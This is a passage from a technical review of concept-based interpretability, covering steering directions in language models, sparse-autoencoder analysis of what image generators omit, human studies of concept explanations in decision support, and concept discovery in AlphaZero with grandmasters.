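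*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares five ways to find the direction. The simplest is the difference in means from AxBench. Three others use principal component analysis, linear regression and logistic regression.

The fifth, the Recursive Feature Machine, is the basis of *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which the journal *Science* published in February 2026. It first trains a nonlinear predictor that estimates how strongly the concept is present in an activation, based on similar activations in the training data. It then measures which directions affect that estimate most. With ∇f for the gradient of the predictor at one example, it averages over all examples the matrix

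M = average of (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ

and takes the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the estimate is most sensitive overall. Before that, it repeats the procedure a few times, each time stretching the data along the directions that mattered in the previous round.

The method does not simply average the gradients, because opposite effects would cancel out. If three examples have the gradients (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0, 0.33), so the two largest effects disappear. The matrix M has 2.67 and 0.33 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector is (1, 0), the dimension that matters most. The opposite vector, (−1, 0), is equally valid, so *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), which also uses the method, chooses the sign that makes the scores rise with the labels.

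The *Science* paper tested 512 concepts. Newer and larger models were easier to steer, directions learned in one language also worked in others, and adding several directions could steer a model towards several concepts at once. Classifiers that used concept directions detected hallucinations and toxic text more accurately than language models that judged the text directly.

These results make supervised directions a practical alternative to searching an SAE for a suitable feature, since the user starts with the concept and needs only examples of it. But the direction captures everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. An instruction to sound afraid of spiders may also make the answers more personal or more dramatic, just as TCAV's "CEO" direction also captured suits. Sensitivity to a direction also differs from control, since moving along (1, 0) in the small case above raises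 the estimate for one example and lowers it for another.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a stronger reason for caution. He trained a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he adds it. He also trained two directions that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task. If a direction simply represented a concept, adding it more strongly should strengthen that concept, and adding two directions together should produce both concepts.

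Hewitt searched for directions with these effects, so his experiments show that the effects are possible but not how often they occur. Directions learned from contrasting prompts may be much less prone to them. Still, a direction that works at one strength needs a separate test at any other strength, as does each combination of directions. This also applies to Steerling, because directions added in its earlier layers pass through the same kind of nonlinear processing.

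### What image generators leave out

Researchers can use concepts to find out what an image generator fails to draw. Concept bottlenecks are a poor tool for this because someone has to list the concepts first. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead used an archetypal sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*.

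They took photographs with captions and had a generator draw a new picture from each caption. They then ran the photographs and the generated pictures through the image model DINOv2, and the SAE turned the activations into feature strengths. For each feature, they computed

δ = σ(average strength in generated pictures − average strength in photographs)

where σ is the logistic function, so a feature that is equally strong in both sets gets 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. If "bird feeder" averaged 3 in the photographs and 0.5 in the generated pictures, δ would be σ(−2.5) = 0.08, and the concept would count as suppressed.

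In four image generators, including two versions of Stable Diffusion, concept discovery found suppressed concepts such as bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated ones such as wooden backgrounds and palm trees. It also identified individual images that closely reproduced templates from the training data. Concept discovery is useful here because people would be unlikely to include the white space on documents in a list of concepts to check.

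The thresholds favour prominent concepts, because a δ below 0.1 requires average strength to drop by about 2.2. Unless researchers rescale the strengths first, a rare concept that averages 1 in photographs could vanish and still get a δ of 0.27.

The SAE also analyzes the finished pictures, not the generator's activations, so it can show that bird feeders are missing but not why. The generator may be unable to draw them, or the captions may not have mentioned them. Checking the captions or asking the generator directly for a bird feeder would help distinguish between these explanations.

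## Tests with people, 2022–2026

An explanation can match a model's computation and still not help the person reading it. Studies have tested whether people like concept explanations, can predict a model's answers from them, and make better decisions with them. Success on one test does not guarantee success on the others. For example, a doctor might like a list of skin features and correctly predict the model's diagnosis from it, yet still follow the model when it is wrong.

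### Ratings and preferences

Researchers generally expect people to like concept explanations because, as Poeta and colleagues write, these explanations resemble the way people reason. However, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies and finds that people favoured concept explanations in some but not in others.

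Their own experiment gives a reason to distrust such ratings. Lay people played blackjack with advice from a model and then rated its explanations on a ten-question scale. Players who saw an accurate model's concepts gave an average score of 0.78 out of 1. Players who saw only its suggested moves, with no explanation, gave 0.74. Each person saw only one version, so they could not compare the two.

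### Predicting the model's answer

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 online workers to work out which of four classes a network had chosen for a picture of a scene. Three groups got lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively and marked the ones they could see in the picture. A program then added up the weights of the marked concepts and showed a score for each class. A fourth group got ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

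| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | not tested | 60.0% |

Random guessing would score 25 percent. For the concept groups, the last column treats the class with the highest score as the person's prediction. The researchers used only pictures for which marking the concepts correctly would lead to the model's answer, so perfect recognition would have scored 100 percent. People therefore got more than a third of the answers wrong because they missed concepts or marked ones that weren't there. The lead over example pictures is small compared with the spread of individual scores, which had a standard deviation above 20 points in every group.

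The workers also chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the model more often. Most (82 percent) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues call 32 an upper bound. That is too strong, because people predicted the model's output about as well with 32 concepts as with 8, and mainly just took longer. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) fills in the concept scores itself, so its users would rarely have to check every concept. Still, few people would want to read all 112 concepts in the usual CBM for birds.

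### The example pictures behind an explanation

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that an explanation can depend heavily on the labelled pictures used to produce it. They explained one scene classifier twice, once with each of two image collections in Broden. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

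Network Dissection gave very different labels to 60 of 123 neurons depending on whether it used pictures from Pascal or ADE20k. One neuron's label changed from "pool table" to "horse". For TCAV, the researchers learned directions for 32 concepts from each collection. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, so they were almost at right angles, although each recognised its concept well within its own collection. The researchers suspect differences in what the collections contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of the Pascal pictures and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k ones. The researchers recommend using pictures similar to the model's training data, which fits the later finding that directions learned from unrelated patterns transfer badly.

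Some concepts are also harder to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. The explanation "It is a bathroom because there is a toilet" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet. In average precision, adjusted for how common each class or concept is, the scene classifier scored 43 for bathrooms. Linear classifiers trained to detect the concepts scored 40 for toilets, 19 for showers and 13 for countertops. The median score was 7.6 for Broden's concepts and 37.5 for the scenes. On the bird dataset CUB, the median was 2.3 for attributes and 65.9 for species.

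If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than showers, it probably doesn't identify bathrooms mainly by their showers. But the comparison favours the classes, because the entire network was trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier using existing activations. CUB's noisy attribute labels would also lower its concepts' scores. The result is a good reason to doubt that these concepts cause the network's answers, but it doesn't prove that they don't.

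### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether concepts improve decisions. Its two studies had 705 participants in total. In one, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, whether a bird was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow.

Each person classified ten items without learning which answers were right, and the five most accurate people in each group received a £5 bonus. The researchers assigned people to one of four groups:

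- The *unaided* group got no help.
- The *label-only* group saw the model's answer.
- The *fixed-concepts* group also saw which of six concepts the model had detected.
- The *interactive* group could switch those concepts on and off and see whether the model's answer changed.

The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on 80 percent of them, which is the score someone would get by always following it.

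| Study | Unaided | Label only | Fixed concepts | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

In the email study, all three groups with support were significantly more accurate than the unaided group, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Most of the gain came with the model's answer alone. The concepts helped on emails the model got wrong, where people with fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people with only the model's answer (p = 0.047).

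In the bird study, only the two groups with concepts were significantly more accurate than the unaided group. However, neither was significantly more accurate than the label-only group, so the overall figures do not establish an advantage for concepts over the label alone. The best groups did only three points better than a person who accepted every answer from the model.

The tasks favoured concept models. They had only two classes and six concepts, and the researchers chose bird photographs in which every concept was visible. They also removed the senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address can reveal a fraud but was not one of the model's concepts. In an office, people would see the address whether or not they used a model.

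### People who never touched the concepts

In the interactive groups, 36 percent of people in the email study and 35 percent in the bird study never changed a concept. Those who did mostly used the feature as intended. In the bird study, people changed 33 percent of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5 percent of those it had right. In the email study, the figures were 22 and 9 percent.

For birds, people were right 88 percent of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79 percent when they had not. For emails, changing a concept made no significant difference. When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never changed a concept, the interactive bird group's accuracy rose from 83 to 86 percent, significantly higher than the label-only group's (p = 0.049).

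This last comparison has a self-selection problem. People who choose to try the controls may be more motivated than those who do not, and might have done better with any kind of help. Excluding those who did not try the controls removes some of the interactive group's least engaged members. Similar people remain in the label-only group because they cannot be identified there, so random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable.

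Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement in the email study. Their detailed results weaken that argument, since the interactive group's odds of a right answer in that study rose from 1.65 times those of the unaided group before the exclusion to 2.04 times afterwards. The interactive group still did not differ significantly from the label-only group. A fairer test would require everyone in one group to use the controls and compare all of them with everyone in another group.

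The bird study also lost many more participants than the email study (38 percent versus 9 percent), mostly because they failed attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the unaided group and only 9 in the interactive group. The checks were instructions hidden in the on-screen text, which unaided participants had less reason to read. If the exclusions left an unusually attentive unaided group, the study may understate how much the model helped. The results did not change when the researchers analysed only the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned entirely at random.

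Bogani and colleagues think the concepts worked better for birds because the task was less familiar and the concepts were clearer. Two of the researchers labelled the items themselves and agreed on 90 percent of the bird concepts and 74 percent of the email concepts. But the email model also missed most examples of some concepts. On a larger test set, it found only 7 percent of the emails labelled as asking the reader to open an attachment and 24 percent of those asking for a reply. The studies cannot separate the effect of vague concepts from that of poor detection.

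Seeing wrong concepts may also lead people to reject correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people who could not change the model's concepts tended to follow its correct answers less often when more of the concepts were wrong, while people who could change them showed no such tendency. The difference between the two trends was significant (p = 0.042), but the decline in the first group was not significant by itself.

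Concepts had little effect on how people felt about the model. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the supported groups in either study. People who had used the controls agreed slightly less than the label-only groups that the system could outperform a novice, which may be a healthy reaction to seeing a model's mistakes.

### Dermatologists and card players

Many CBMs are intended for experts, but there is little evidence from tests with experts. Furby and colleagues asked 12 doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise to each classify ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. All participants saw the model's answer and its concepts, and could change the concepts. Half also saw heat maps.

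The doctors were right on 78 percent of the photographs, and the model was right on 70 percent. No doctor worked without the model or saw only its answer, so the study cannot show whether the model or its concepts helped. Doctors with heat maps were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for those without, but with six people in each group the difference was not significant.

The seven doctors who changed concepts agreed with the model's original answer on 66 percent of the photographs where they did so, compared with 82 percent of other photographs. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that interventions help doctors trust the model the right amount, since 66 percent is close to its actual accuracy. However, a doctor who already doubts an answer is more likely to change concepts, so the disagreement may have come first. Agreeing with a model 70 percent of the time also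 helps only if the model is right in those cases. Doctors who changed concepts were hardly more accurate than those who did not (78.6 against 78.0 percent).

The doctors' corrections mostly made the concept scores more accurate, but they did not generally improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. By contrast, Koh and colleagues had found large gains with simulated experts, although later simulations on the same collection of skin images showed that corrections could increase a model's errors.

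In the blackjack study, Furby and colleagues divided 104 people into eight groups of 13. Half the groups used a model that nearly always recommended the best move, and half used a deliberately weakened one. Showing concepts raised players' accuracy from 84.6 to 91.0 percent with the good model and from 78.1 to 81.4 percent with the weakened one. The combined improvement was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which does not account for the possibility that concepts do harm. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

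Being able to change the concepts brought no significant gain, and only 23 of the 52 players with that option used it. Players agreed with the model more often when they had used the controls, and Furby and colleagues think some of this trust was misplaced. Bogani and colleagues point out that the controls were sliders, even for yes-or-no facts such as whether the dealer's card was a ten, and that people may not have known what a value in between meant. They also criticise the lack of an unaided group. Each player played one game without the model, averaging 74 percent, but it was always the first game, so practice may explain part of the later improvement.

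*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) tested concepts as a teaching tool. According to Bogani and colleagues, people played a game alone, then with concept explanations, then alone again. Those who had seen concepts improved more across two such games. This is evidence that people can learn from concepts, which is different from making better decisions while a model advises them. Each group had only 15 people, who could not change the concepts.

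### Chess concepts without names

All of these studies used concepts that people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people, and tried to teach people those concepts. AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

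When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept lies behind the preference and looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separates the chosen continuation from a worse one:

v · (activation in the chosen line) ≥ v · (activation in the worse line), at every move

Among the directions that satisfy this, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most of its numbers to zero. Suppose the activations after two successive moves are (3, 1) and (4, 2) in the chosen line, and (1, 1) and (2, 3) in the worse one. The differences are (2, 0) and (2, −1). If the chosen line must score at least 1 higher along *v* after each move, the smallest solution is *v* = (0.5, 0), which uses only the first number. Without a required margin, a direction of all zeros would satisfy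 the condition. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero avoids, and compared the chosen line with several worse ones to reduce noise.

The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, because the knowledge that separated the versions was probably hard to learn and learned late. They then filtered the directions in two ways.

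The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each direction, the researchers collected positions in which it separated good continuations from bad ones. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on others. Training on a useful concept's positions should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

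The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set could reconstruct it more closely than the human set, however many basic directions they allowed. This removed another 27.1 percent. A direction that passes fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but a grandmaster might still know the idea and rarely get to use it.

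Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
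| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 percent. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke one of Black's pawns to advance, then retreated it to the same square. The advance weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen later for a knight and a bishop, a trade that would otherwise lose. In a second puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster called the move useful but the plan "not natural". He went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

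The result is encouraging, but the study was too small to establish much, with four people and about four puzzles per concept before and after training. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The published standard error of 0.12 looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3.

The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although the researchers had made this comparison for the student network. The grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty, which matters a lot when there are only four.

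### New words or familiar ones

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for concepts like these. Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, also co-wrote the chess study.

The argument starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. Calling a unit in a language model a "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume it tracks what they mean by sentiment. An unfamiliar name would remind them to check whether it does. A word is also shorter than a description and can combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". Words that stay in use tend to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative, and Hewitt and colleagues want explanations at that level of detail.

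The demonstration added new words to a language model. Each word gets its own list of numbers, which training adjusts while the rest of the model stays fixed. One word stood for a length limit and another for varied answers, and users could put both in ordinary prompts. A third stood for what the model itself treats as a good answer. Only this third word conveys a machine concept to people, as the paper's title describes, since the first two convey human concepts to the machine.

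Hewitt and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that larger models will come to share human concepts. They reply that superhuman systems should widen the gap, since these systems will know things that people do not. Another is that existing words can describe anything, to which they reply that the descriptions may be too long to use.

The best argument for familiar words is stronger than these objections, and part of it comes from chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be read accurately from the network's activations, even though AlphaZero never saw a human game. Familiar concepts can therefore describe much of what even a superhuman system represents. The grandmasters also learned from examples alone, so a new word may matter less than well-chosen examples.

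Hewitt and colleagues concede that being able to refer to a concept with a new word is different from understanding it, and that people can learn only concepts just beyond what they already know. World champions may be able to understand AlphaZero's ideas when most players cannot. The online workers who tried to predict a network's answers missed many familiar objects in photographs. Bogani and colleagues think that concepts help decisions most when they are easy to identify. A doctor with a few minutes per patient can dispute "white throat" or "bone spur" at once, but would need training before disputing a word invented for a machine's concept.

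New words therefore seem more useful to researchers who study a system for months than to people who must act on its advice. An experiment could test whether they help even researchers by teaching one group a new word from examples and giving another group the same examples with a description in ordinary language. If the word helps, the first group should predict the model's behaviour better, or at least as well in less time.
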